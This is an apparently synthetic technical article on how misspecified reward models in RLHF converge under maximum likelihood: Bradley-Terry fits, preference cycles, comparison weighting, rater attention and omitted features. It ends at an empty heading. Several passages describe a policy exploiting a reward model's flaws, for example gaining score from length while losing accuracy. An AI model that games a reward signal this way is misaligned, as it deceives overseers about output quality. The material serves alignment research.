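# What a misspecified reward model learns and what optimizing it rewards

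## Reward models, maximum likelihood and what a wrong model converges to

A reward model is a learned function that gives each response from a language model a single number meant to reflect how much people prefer it. Developers use reward models because good answers are hard to describe in a formula, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. They train the reward model on these choices, then train the language model further so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

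The score stands in for the true reward, which is the score the designers would want optimized but nobody can write down. The two can differ because there were too few votes, or because no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the pattern in the votes, however many there are. Statisticians call a model with the second problem misspecified. Fitting a misspecified model converges without any visible failure, often to a single answer that a theorem from the 1960s identifies.

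### From votes to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the pipeline in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI fitted a six-billion-parameter reward model to the comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the fine-tuned model towards higher scores from the reward model. The model being trained is called the policy, and mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base policy is the policy before this last step.

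A single preference label carries very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence advising the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second reply, which was longer, more up to date and more cautious, but the label does not record which of these differences mattered.

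To get from votes to scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equivalently, the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$ is the log odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that raters choose $y_1$ to the probability that they choose $y_2$. A difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of 1.39 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance that raters choose $y_1$.

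Training looks for the scores under which the observed votes are most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. In practice this means minimizing the log loss, the average over all votes of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{winner}})-r(x,y_{\text{loser}})\big).$$

When the reward gap is 1.39 in favour of one response, a vote for that response adds 0.22 to the loss and a vote against it adds 1.61. If raters choose that response 80% of the time, this gap gives the lowest average loss.

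The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. OpenAI chose the constant so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers the language model computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features.

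The policy step maximizes the learned score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the optimization strength. The InstructGPT paper and many others use $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of our $\beta$. The best policy under this objective is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of $\beta$ times the score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also matters for the fitting step.

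### KL divergence, and where a wrong model ends up

KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a vote with two outcomes, where raters choose the first response with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For $p=0.8$ and $q=0.6$, the divergence with natural logarithms is $0.8\times0.288-0.2\times0.693$, or about 0.092. This is the extra log loss from predicting 60% when the truth is 80%, which raises the average loss per vote from 0.500 to 0.592. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also not symmetric. If the truth is 60% and the prediction is 80%, it is 0.105.

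The classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume that the true distribution belongs to the model's family. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked what happens when it doesn't, and credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first considering the question, independently of each other. Huber's 1967 paper gave very general conditions under which the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit. White emphasized that this limit is the parameter whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

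The derivation takes one line. Let $g$ be the distribution that generates the data and $f_\theta$ the model with parameter $\theta$. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, and

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(X)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

The first term on the right does not involve $\theta$, so maximizing the likelihood minimizes the divergence. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) call the resulting distribution the KL projection of the truth onto the model. *Maximum likelihood* (Arellano, 2020) uses the standard names for the parameter, "true value" if the model contains the truth and "pseudo-true value" if it does not. For preference data, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training minimizes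 the average divergence over pairs.

Arellano lists four conditions for the theorem: a closed and bounded set of parameters, a log-likelihood that converges uniformly to its limit, a limit that is continuous, and a limit with exactly one maximum. Reward models don't meet the last condition until someone fixes the constant that can be added to every score without changing the likelihood. After that, a score that is a weighted sum of features has at most one best fit, provided the feature differences in the data vary in every direction. Even then, a best fit may not exist. If every rater prefers A to B, a larger gap between their scores always fits better, so no finite scores fit best. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) therefore assumes that the minimum exists. It proves that, with independent comparisons and any fixed prior that rules nothing out, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on the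 same minimizer, so such a prior does not correct the misspecification.

In neural networks, many parameter settings produce identical scores and training may stop short of the best fit, so the theorem describes what an ideal fit would reach.

Real votes are not quite independent either. Comparisons from one ranking of the same answers are highly correlated, and OpenAI found that shuffling them together as if they were separate data points made the reward model overfit in a single pass. The theorem can still apply if one treats each prompt, with all its comparisons, as the independent unit. White's later monograph also covers dependent data, as Shalizi notes in a review, and requires only convergence to the best approximation to the truth.

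### A wrong model with unlimited data

Suppose a reward model can use only one fact about a pair of responses, namely which is longer. In half of the pairs the longer response is also the correct one, and raters choose it 90% of the time. In the other half the longer response is wrong, and raters choose it 40% of the time. The model has to predict the same probability $q$ that the longer response wins in both cases. Since longer responses win 65% of all votes, the expected log loss is

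$$-0.65\log q-0.35\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=0.65$. Longer responses get a bonus of $\log(0.65/0.35)\approx0.62$.

So the pseudo-true model gives a long wrong answer a higher score than a short correct one, even though raters choose the correct one 60% of the time. Its fitted probability is too low in one half of the data and too high in the other, leaving an average divergence of 0.148 per vote.

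Sampling error shrinks as votes accumulate. The estimate of $q$ has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 votes, half a point with 10,000, and a twentieth of a point with a million. But the 25-point gap between the model's 65% and the raters' 40% remains, so a developer who watched only the error bars would grow more confident in the wrong number. The error bars may themselves be off, since White showed that the standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification. The Stanford notes give a corrected formula for the variance, the "sandwich" estimator, but it measures only the scatter around the pseudo-true value and not how far that value is from the truth.

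What a misspecified reward model converges to also depends on which pairs the raters see. If the longer response were wrong in 90% of the pairs instead of half, longer responses would win only 45% of votes, and the model would learn a penalty for length instead of a bonus, even though nobody's preferences had changed. In a correctly specified model, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the estimate, as long as the pairs are varied enough to determine the parameters. The lecture notes *Model Selection* make the same point about the generalized method of moments, another family of estimators, whose weights affect only efficiency when the model is right but change what the estimate converges to when it is wrong.

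A misspecified model can still be useful. In Arellano's example, a linear regression wrongly assumes constant noise, but its coefficients still describe how the average outcome changes with each variable. If the average is really a curve, the coefficients describe only the best straight line through it. White writes in the abstract that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". For a reward model, the parameter of interest is usually the ranking of responses, and whether the model still ranks them correctly depends on which of its assumptions are wrong.

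### Two different KL divergences

RLHF uses KL divergence twice, and the two uses are easy to run together because the arithmetic is the same.

Fitting a reward model by minimizing the log loss also minimizes the KL divergence from the raters' true choice probabilities to the model's predictions, taken over the two possible outcomes of a vote. This holds even though the true probabilities are unknown, so the divergence itself can't be computed. Any divergence left at the minimum is due to misspecification.

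Policy training uses the divergence from the new policy to the base policy, over whole responses. Developers compute it from the two models' probabilities and choose how much weight to give it. One of its purposes, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is to keep the policy's output close to the reward model's training samples. Liu and colleagues likewise say it helps prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

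Suppose the base policy writes a long response 60% of the time and the optimized policy 80% of the time, and nothing else about the responses changes. The divergence is 0.092, the same figure as in the voting example above, but here it measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It doesn't depend on whether raters prefer long responses. A policy identical to the base policy has zero divergence, even if its responses are terrible. If the reward model overvalues length, the divergence penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards long responses but doesn't correct the reward model's score.

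### Where misspecification comes from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive, that a single score underlies them and that annotators don't differ. It says that real data often break these assumptions. A reward model can be misspecified in three main ways.

Some patterns of votes cannot be reproduced by giving each option a single score. One example is a cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Majority preferences that form a consistent ranking can also fail to fit, because the Bradley-Terry model requires log odds to add. If A beats B by three to one and B beats C by three to one, A must beat C by nine to one. If raters choose A over C only three times in four, no set of scores fits all three results, even though the majority preferences rank A first and C last.

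A suitable score may also exist that the reward model cannot represent. The length-only model above is an extreme case because it omits correctness. An omitted feature is a property that affects the true reward but that the reward model cannot represent or does not use. A modern reward model has thousands of features and usually adjusts them during training, so it is harder to say what it cannot represent. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not guarantee that the features include whatever separates a sound argument from a plausible one.

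OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for, and some presumably reflects people who want different things. But even when raters want the same thing, their pooled votes may not fit the model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The log odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per unit of difference for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, a factor of six. If two raters at those extremes each follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare three responses spaced one unit apart in quality, their pooled votes favour the better of two adjacent responses 77% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with a single score for each response would then predict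 that the top response beats the bottom one 92% of the time, but the pooled figure is 85%.

Collecting more votes of the same kind fixes none of these problems. In the three-to-one example, extra votes would only make it more certain that the log odds do not add up. More comparisons of long and short answers would not give the model a way to represent correctness, and more votes from the same mixed pool of raters would reproduce the same mixture. Xing argues that when raters notice some differences more readily than others, the Bradley-Terry target itself can be wrong, even with unlimited data and before any policy has been optimized against it. Changing the model or what the votes record can help. A larger model may represent the missing feature, and large datasets are useful for training larger models, which is probably why more data so often looks like the remedy. Labels that identify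 the rater make it possible to fit different people separately. Neither change would let the model represent a cycle in one person's preferences, because any model that gives each response a single number has to rank the responses in a line.

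## Proofs about the fit when no score can match the votes

Some patterns of votes don't correspond to any set of scores. If the reward model can give each response whatever score fits best, no feature is missing, and any misfit left after unlimited votes comes from the votes themselves. Pukdee et al. and Xing have worked out when a misfit occurs in this case and which scores training converges to.

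### When a score exists

Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log odds that raters choose A over B. If scores reproduce the votes exactly, then $\ell_{AB}=r_A-r_B$, and the differences cancel around any loop of comparisons:

$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

Xing also proves the converse, that a score exists if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. The score can be constructed by giving one response a score of zero and scoring every other response by adding up the log odds along any path of comparisons from it to the first. The loop condition guarantees that all paths from the same response give the same total.

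Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 73% of the time. Each log odds is 1, so they sum to 3 around the loop, not zero, and no score can match the votes. The three-to-one example in the previous section also has no matching score, even though its majorities form a ranking, because $1.10+1.10-1.10$ is not zero.

If raters have compared every pair, checking the loops of three is enough to find any contradiction, but it may not be when pairs are missing. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which introduced this kind of analysis to ranking, gives an example in which every loop of three is consistent but a loop of six is not. Preference datasets leave out nearly all possible pairs, so a contradiction may show up only in long loops.

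Pukdee and colleagues approach the question from the way a dataset comes about. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning responses come from one distribution $p_+$ and the losing responses from another, $p_-$, and that the two draws are independent. Then a score always exists, and it is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A response four times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of $\log 4\approx1.39$. Conversely, whenever a score exists, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same preference probabilities.

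Pukdee and colleagues therefore warn about datasets in which someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, since the winner then depends on the loser. But if each edited response is compared only with its own original, the comparisons contain no loops, so scores can match any split of the votes short of unanimity. A contradiction can arise only if raters also compare these responses with others.

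### What training matches instead

For a single prompt, the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues mentioned in the previous section says that the expected log loss equals

$$\text{constant}+\sum_{\text{pairs }\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that raters choose $i$ over $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The shares $w_{ij}$ make up the comparison distribution, which records how often raters see each pair, whatever they choose.

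The proof applies the previous section's one-line derivation to the votes on each pair and adds up the results.

The weights affect the limit only when no score fits every pair exactly. Improving the fit on one pair then makes the fit worse on another, and the weights determine the compromise. Pairs that raters never see have zero weight.

At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. This gives one equation for each response $i$:

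$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The left side is the number of times $i$ wins in the data, and the right side is the number of wins the model predicts for it. So the best fit matches each response's total number of wins, even if it gets particular pairs wrong. If raters see the three pairs in the 73% cycle equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

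Pukdee and colleagues used this property to test the theorem in a simulation. Sixteen random items served as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network defined the true reward of each response to a prompt. One set of votes followed the Bradley-Terry model with this reward. They made the other set by adding as many as 20 three-way cycles per prompt. Each cycle gave each of its responses extra wins against one opponent and took away the same number against another, so their total wins, and therefore the best fit, stayed the same. They then trained networks of the same design on both sets.

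| | Error in the learned reward, 128 samples | Error in the learned reward, 131,072 samples | Error in vote probabilities, 128 samples | Error in vote probabilities, 131,072 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry votes | 0.242 | 0.098 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Votes with added cycles | 0.253 | 0.073 | 0.102 | 0.066 |

In both cases the learned reward approached the same target. At 131,072 samples, the error in the vote probabilities was more than twice as large for the votes with cycles than for the votes without them. The error with cycles was still falling slowly, so it had not quite reached its minimum at 0.066.

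The simulation confirms where training converges. But it can't show whether converging there is good, because it uses cycles that leave the target equal to the true reward, while other violations make the two differ.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log odds are

$$\ell_{AB}=1,\qquad \ell_{AC}=1,\qquad \ell_{BC}=5,$$

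measured in some small unit $\varepsilon$. Every majority favours the better response. The log odds from A to B, B to C and back to A sum to $1+5-1=5$, so no score fits.

When the log odds are small, the fit is easy to calculate. Near zero, $\sigma(t)$ is very close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac t4$, which turns the equations for the win totals into linear ones. Xing proves that the solution is then the weighted least-squares projection of the log odds, up to an error that shrinks with the cube of their size. In other words, the scores minimize

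$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)\big)^2.$$

Set C's score to zero, call the other two scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and suppose that raters see the three pairs equally often. The equation for A balances its errors against B and C:

$$\big(1-(r_A-r_B)\big)+(1-r_A)=0,\quad\text{so}\quad 2r_A-r_B=2.$$

For B, which loses to A by 1 and beats C by 5,

$$\big(-1-(r_B-r_A)\big)+(5-r_B)=0,\quad\text{so}\quad 2r_B-r_A=4.$$

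The solution is $r_A=8/3$ and $r_B=10/3$. The fit ranks B first, although A is the best response and raters prefer it to both others.

The same thing happens with ordinary percentages. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Solving the exact equations gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model predicts that B beats A 53% of the time.

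The win totals explain the reversal. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. B's large margin over C, the weakest response, is enough to place it above A, which beats both B and C narrowly.

Ranking options by their average share of wins is called the Borda count. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes the known result that the Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking when raters see all pairs equally often. One requirement in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, is that if the majority choices between pairs form a ranking, the result should follow it. The three-item fit breaks this requirement. Earlier work described in *Enforcing Axioms* found that the best linear reward can break it too, and adapted a different voting rule to satisfy it.

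### Changing the pairs changes the ranking

With three responses and unequal weights on the pairs, the small-gap formula divides the loop's total of 5 into errors on the three pairs. Each pair's error is inversely proportional to how often raters see it, so a pair they rarely see has most of the error.

| Share of comparisons (AB / AC / BC) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
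| 20% / 40% / 40% | 2.25 | 3.75 | 0 | B |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0 | B |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | tie |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 3.14 | 2.86 | 0 | A |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 4.46 | 4.23 | 0 | A |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. If the other two pairs are equally common, A comes first only when more than half of the comparisons are between A and B. A also comes first when A and C are rarely compared, because overstating A's lead over C then adds little to the loss.

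The fit's ranking also depends on which responses are in the pool. Suppose we add an exact copy of B, which ties with B, to the earlier example with votes of 60%, 60% and 88%. If raters see all six pairs equally often, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins only 59% because the tie lowers its average, so the fit ranks A first again. *Enforcing Axioms* mentions a 2025 result that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can make the fit robust to such copies.

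The effect of the comparison distribution is harder to isolate in real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, using fixed features from a Llama language model, and tested all four rewards on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy. Training on SHP gave 78%, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety, gave 74% and 75%. The researchers also measured how well each dataset's pairs constrain the reward on the test pairs, and the two safety datasets scored lowest. That fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in what their labels reward, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole gap.

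An obvious response is to stop weighting pairs by how often raters saw them. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) propose this for language model leaderboards in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They estimate the probability of each outcome for every pair and prompt, project the log odds onto scores, weighting every pair equally, and then average the scores over prompts. They use the observed votes to correct errors in the estimated probabilities, giving more weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to be selected.

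In simulations with votes that increasingly departed from the Bradley-Terry model, this estimator came closer to the projected scores than one that assumed the model was correct. The second estimator did better when the votes followed the model.

In the three-item example, the method would give scores of $8/3$, $10/3$ and 0 for every row of the table. The target no longer depends on the comparison distribution, but B still comes first. Equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and in this example it reverses the ranking.

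Frauen and colleagues also allow other definitions of a score. One is rank centrality, which scores each option by the share of time a hypothetical rater would spend on it if they kept moving between options and favoured moves to the ones people prefer. With the 60%, 60% and 88% votes, this gives A 0.39, B 0.35 and C 0.26, which is the right order. So the reversal comes from the Bradley-Terry projection.

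The equal-weight projection would be hard to apply to reward models. Frauen and colleagues caution that the correction becomes unstable when some pairs have very small selection probabilities. They applied it to 20 language models, where the same two models are compared many times. Reward models have to score an enormous number of possible responses, and raters see almost none of the possible pairs.

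### How much information the fit loses

The projection splits the log odds into a part that scores can represent and a leftover part, $\ell^{\text{cyc}}$, that circulates around loops. Xing proves that, for small log odds, the smallest average KL divergence any score can reach is

$$\frac18\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,\big(\ell^{\text{cyc}}_{ij}\big)^2.$$

The one-eighth comes from the KL divergence, which is about $(u-v)^2/8$ for two probabilities near one half with log odds $u$ and $v$.

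In the three-item example with equal weights, the leftover is $5/3$ on each pair, so the loss is about $0.35\,\varepsilon^2$ per vote. The rule gives 0.056 at $\varepsilon=0.4$, where the exact loss is 0.042, and 0.125 for the 73% cycle, where the exact loss is 0.111. Xing has also measured leftovers of this kind in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models.

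The fit can rank responses wrongly even when it predicts the votes almost as well as possible. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the three majorities are 52%, 52% and 62%, and the fit still ranks B above A. Its loss is only about 0.0035 per vote higher than if it predicted the actual vote shares. A developer would hardly notice this difference in the training loss, which is close to 0.69 when votes are nearly even.

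### Differences that are close and differences that are hidden

In Xing's example, raters notice B's advantage over C far more readily than A's advantage over C, although the second is twice as large. Xing explains such votes by limited attention and models the log odds as

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+a_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

$R$ is the true reward, the judgement raters would reach if they took everything relevant into account. The attention multiplier $a_{ij}\ge0$ is large when the difference is easy to see and zero when nobody notices it. The default $\eta_{ij}$ covers influences unrelated to quality, such as the order in which the answers appear. In the example, the defaults are zero and the multipliers are 1 for A against B, 1/2 for A against C and 5 for B against C, in the same small unit.

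The formula borrows from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people limit how much information they process because processing it takes effort. Xing states that the formula is motivated by this theory but not fully derived from it.

If the multiplier is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the scores are the true reward, rescaled. If the multiplier varies between pairs, the loop sums are generally not zero. But votes can pass the loop test even when raters are biased. If raters consistently prefer a familiar format, each response's format adds a fixed bonus to its log odds. These bonuses cancel around every loop, so a score that includes the format preference fits the votes perfectly.

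A near-even vote can therefore have two causes. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because close, where the two responses are about equally good, from those that are hard because hidden, where one is much better but raters don't notice why. A true gap of 0.1 with a multiplier of 1 and a true gap of 2 with a multiplier of 0.05 both give log odds of 0.1, so the better response gets 52.5% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry fit treats both as a small gap. Hidden comparisons matter more for safety because they include cases where a fluent answer has a subtle but serious error.

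No analysis of the votes can separate the two, because the votes depend only on the whole expression $\eta+a(R_i-R_j)$. In the three-item example, true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 explain the votes exactly. So do rewards of 10, 9 and 0, with multipliers of 1, 1/10 and 5/9. If defaults are possible as well, any rewards can explain the votes, including ones that put C first. This problem is more basic than the compromise that the Bradley-Terry fit produces, and a larger model or more votes would not solve it.

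Low attention increases the number of votes needed, even when the multiplier is known. One vote's information about the size of the gap is at most $a^2/4$, so halving the multiplier divides this limit by four. Suppose there are no defaults and the true gap between two responses is 1. By Xing's bound, a developer who wants to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error needs at least 4 votes if the multiplier is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1.

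### Recording response times

Several researchers propose recording how long raters take to answer. The proposal uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates noisily at an average rate $v$, called the drift, until it reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$ and the person answers. A more cautious rater has a larger $b$. The probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $2bv$ as the difference in scores. Votes alone can therefore be used to estimate only the product $bv$, not caution and drift separately.

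The average response time in this model is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, which separates the boundary $b$ from the drift $v$. With a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.5, people choose the better option 73% of the time and take 0.92 units of time on average. With a boundary of 0.5 and a drift of 1, they choose it just as often but take 0.23 units on average.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that if all raters share the same boundary, votes and response times together recover the average preference of a group, even when each anonymous rater votes only once. They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The direction of the preferences estimated from votes and times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 from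 votes alone. Votes alone were already close, and choosing between two sums of money is much simpler than judging two essays.

Xing's evidence comes from the experiment with tilted bars described in the previous section. Participants made 31,854 choices, and the experimenters knew the true gap each time because they had set the angles. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time contained 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more than the choice did but still very little, since identifying one of the four possible sizes can take up to two bits.

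Xing concludes that response times contain the information needed to tell a near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to notice. The experiment doesn't establish this, because none of its comparisons had a large difference that was hard to notice. The bars were in plain view, and participants were slower when the gap was small, which is the near-tie case.

In the drift-diffusion model, if a serious error is hard to spot, raters gather little evidence about it, so the drift is low. They choose slowly and split almost evenly, as they would if the two answers were equally good. Echenique and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the drift equals the true difference in value, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) makes the same assumption. Under the model, response times can identify raters who choose hastily, since a low boundary produces fast choices, but they can't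 reveal an error that careful raters miss.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that response times also depend on the rater's speed and the complexity of the task. Their method compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater, and uses only the order of the times. In simulations, with simulated response times, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. In their language-model experiments, they used agreement between annotators instead of response times. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times.

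A more direct test would change how much raters can see. Xing argues that methods for helping human evaluators, such as debates between AI systems, are useful to the extent that they raise the attention multiplier on the comparisons that matter. Such help could also distinguish the two kinds of near-even vote. If a second group of raters gets more time or a fact-checking tool and still splits evenly, the responses are probably close. If the vote moves sharply towards one response, the first group probably missed something, provided the help itself didn't steer the second group.

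## Proofs about the fit when the model is too small for the features that matter

Even if raters notice everything that matters and their votes match a score exactly, a reward model can learn the wrong reward because it cannot use one of the features that affect the votes. Leaving out that feature distorts the weights of the others, and one that raters dislike can end up with a positive weight.

### How a visible feature takes over a missing one's weight

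Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of two features. For a pair of responses, write $k$ for the difference in the feature that the reward model keeps and $o$ for the difference in the feature that it omits. The votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with log odds $ak+bo$, and the reward model predicts log odds of $wk$. By White's theorem, $w$ converges to the value with the smallest average KL divergence from the votes. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

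$$\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\big(\sigma(ak+bo)-\sigma(wk)\big)\big]=0.$$

For small gaps, the linear approximation from the previous section gives

$$w = a + b\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[k\,o]}{\mathbb{E}[k^2]}.$$

The fraction is the slope from regressing the omitted feature on the kept one, which is how much the omitted feature differs, on average, for each unit of difference in the kept one. The kept feature therefore gets its own weight plus that fraction of the omitted feature's weight. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. It is Xing's least-squares rule applied to a weighted sum of features.

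Suppose raters slightly dislike length, with a weight of −0.3, and value accuracy, with a weight of +1.0. The differences in both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because people who check their facts also write more. A reward model that sees only length learns

$$w=-0.3+1.0\times0.5=+0.2.$$

It scores a flaw as a merit. (This example and the similar ones below are our own calculations from White's theorem, not published experiments.)

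The bonus is still sensible as a prediction, because the longer response has the higher true reward in 57% of pairs if the differences are normally distributed. But adding a unit of length without making the response more accurate lowers its true reward by 0.3 and raises its learned score by 0.2. This matters once a policy can choose how long its responses are, a case covered in a later section on moderate optimization.

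As with the length-only model in the first section, different pairs can turn the bonus into a penalty, which happens here if the correlation is below 0.3. It also happens if a developer adds enough pairs in which both responses are equally accurate but differ in length as much as the others do. If such pairs make up a fraction $t$ of the data, the learned weight is $0.2-0.5t$, which is negative when $t$ is above 0.4. The weight reaches its true value of −0.3 only if all the pairs are of this kind.

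### Features that raters don't care about

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study features that don't affect raters' preferences. They analyse direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on votes without a separate reward model. In their setting, this amounts to the same logistic regression on feature differences. They prove that, for small gaps, such a feature "generically" gets a nonzero weight if winning responses have more of it on average than losing ones, or if it correlates with a feature that does matter.

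The word "generically" leaves out an important case. Take one quality feature and one irrelevant feature, and let the model see both. The weight on the irrelevant feature is proportional to

$$\mu_s\Sigma_{cc}-\mu_c\Sigma_{sc}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences between winner and loser in the quality and irrelevant features, $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the mean square of the quality difference, and $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the mean product of the two differences. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight $\theta$ on quality alone, then for small gaps $\mu_c=\theta\Sigma_{cc}/2$ and $\mu_s=\theta\Sigma_{sc}/2$, and the two terms cancel. So a model that includes every feature raters respond to learns to put no weight on the irrelevant feature, even if winners have much more of it. With unlimited data, the irrelevant feature gets weight only if something else is wrong, such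 as the model missing a quality feature that correlates with it.

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant features, with each response labelled the winner half of the time. Ties push the weights on those features towards zero. In the length example, ties that make up a fraction $t$ of the data would reduce the weight to $0.2(1-t)$. The raters in the example dislike length, but ties would never make the weight negative, because the artificial labels don't depend on length.

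Tie training also requires someone to know that the responses are equally good, as a reader pointed out under a LessWrong post about the work, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*. If developers can only judge whether a response looks good after a careful check, they can only make ties between responses that look equally good after that check. According to the reply, which was in agreement, ties would then reduce the weight on looking good at a glance but could not take the model beyond what the careful check measures.

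### Removing a feature on purpose

The omitted-feature formula also applies when a developer notices a length bias and stops the reward model from using length. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, which is not one of the model's features, and that length and a confident tone each have a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and with each other. A model that uses both gives each a weight of 0.33. If the developer removes length and refits the model, the weight on confidence rises to 0.50.

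Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse a different correction in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which subtracts length's estimated contribution from a trained reward model. They prove that, on the data used for the estimate, this sets the reward's linear reliance on length to zero and leaves its reliance on every other measured feature unchanged. A test on that data would therefore show no remaining length bias and no side effects, but the policy produces different data. When they trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length, its responses became shorter but also more overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly.

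### Why an unrelated missing feature shrinks the other weights

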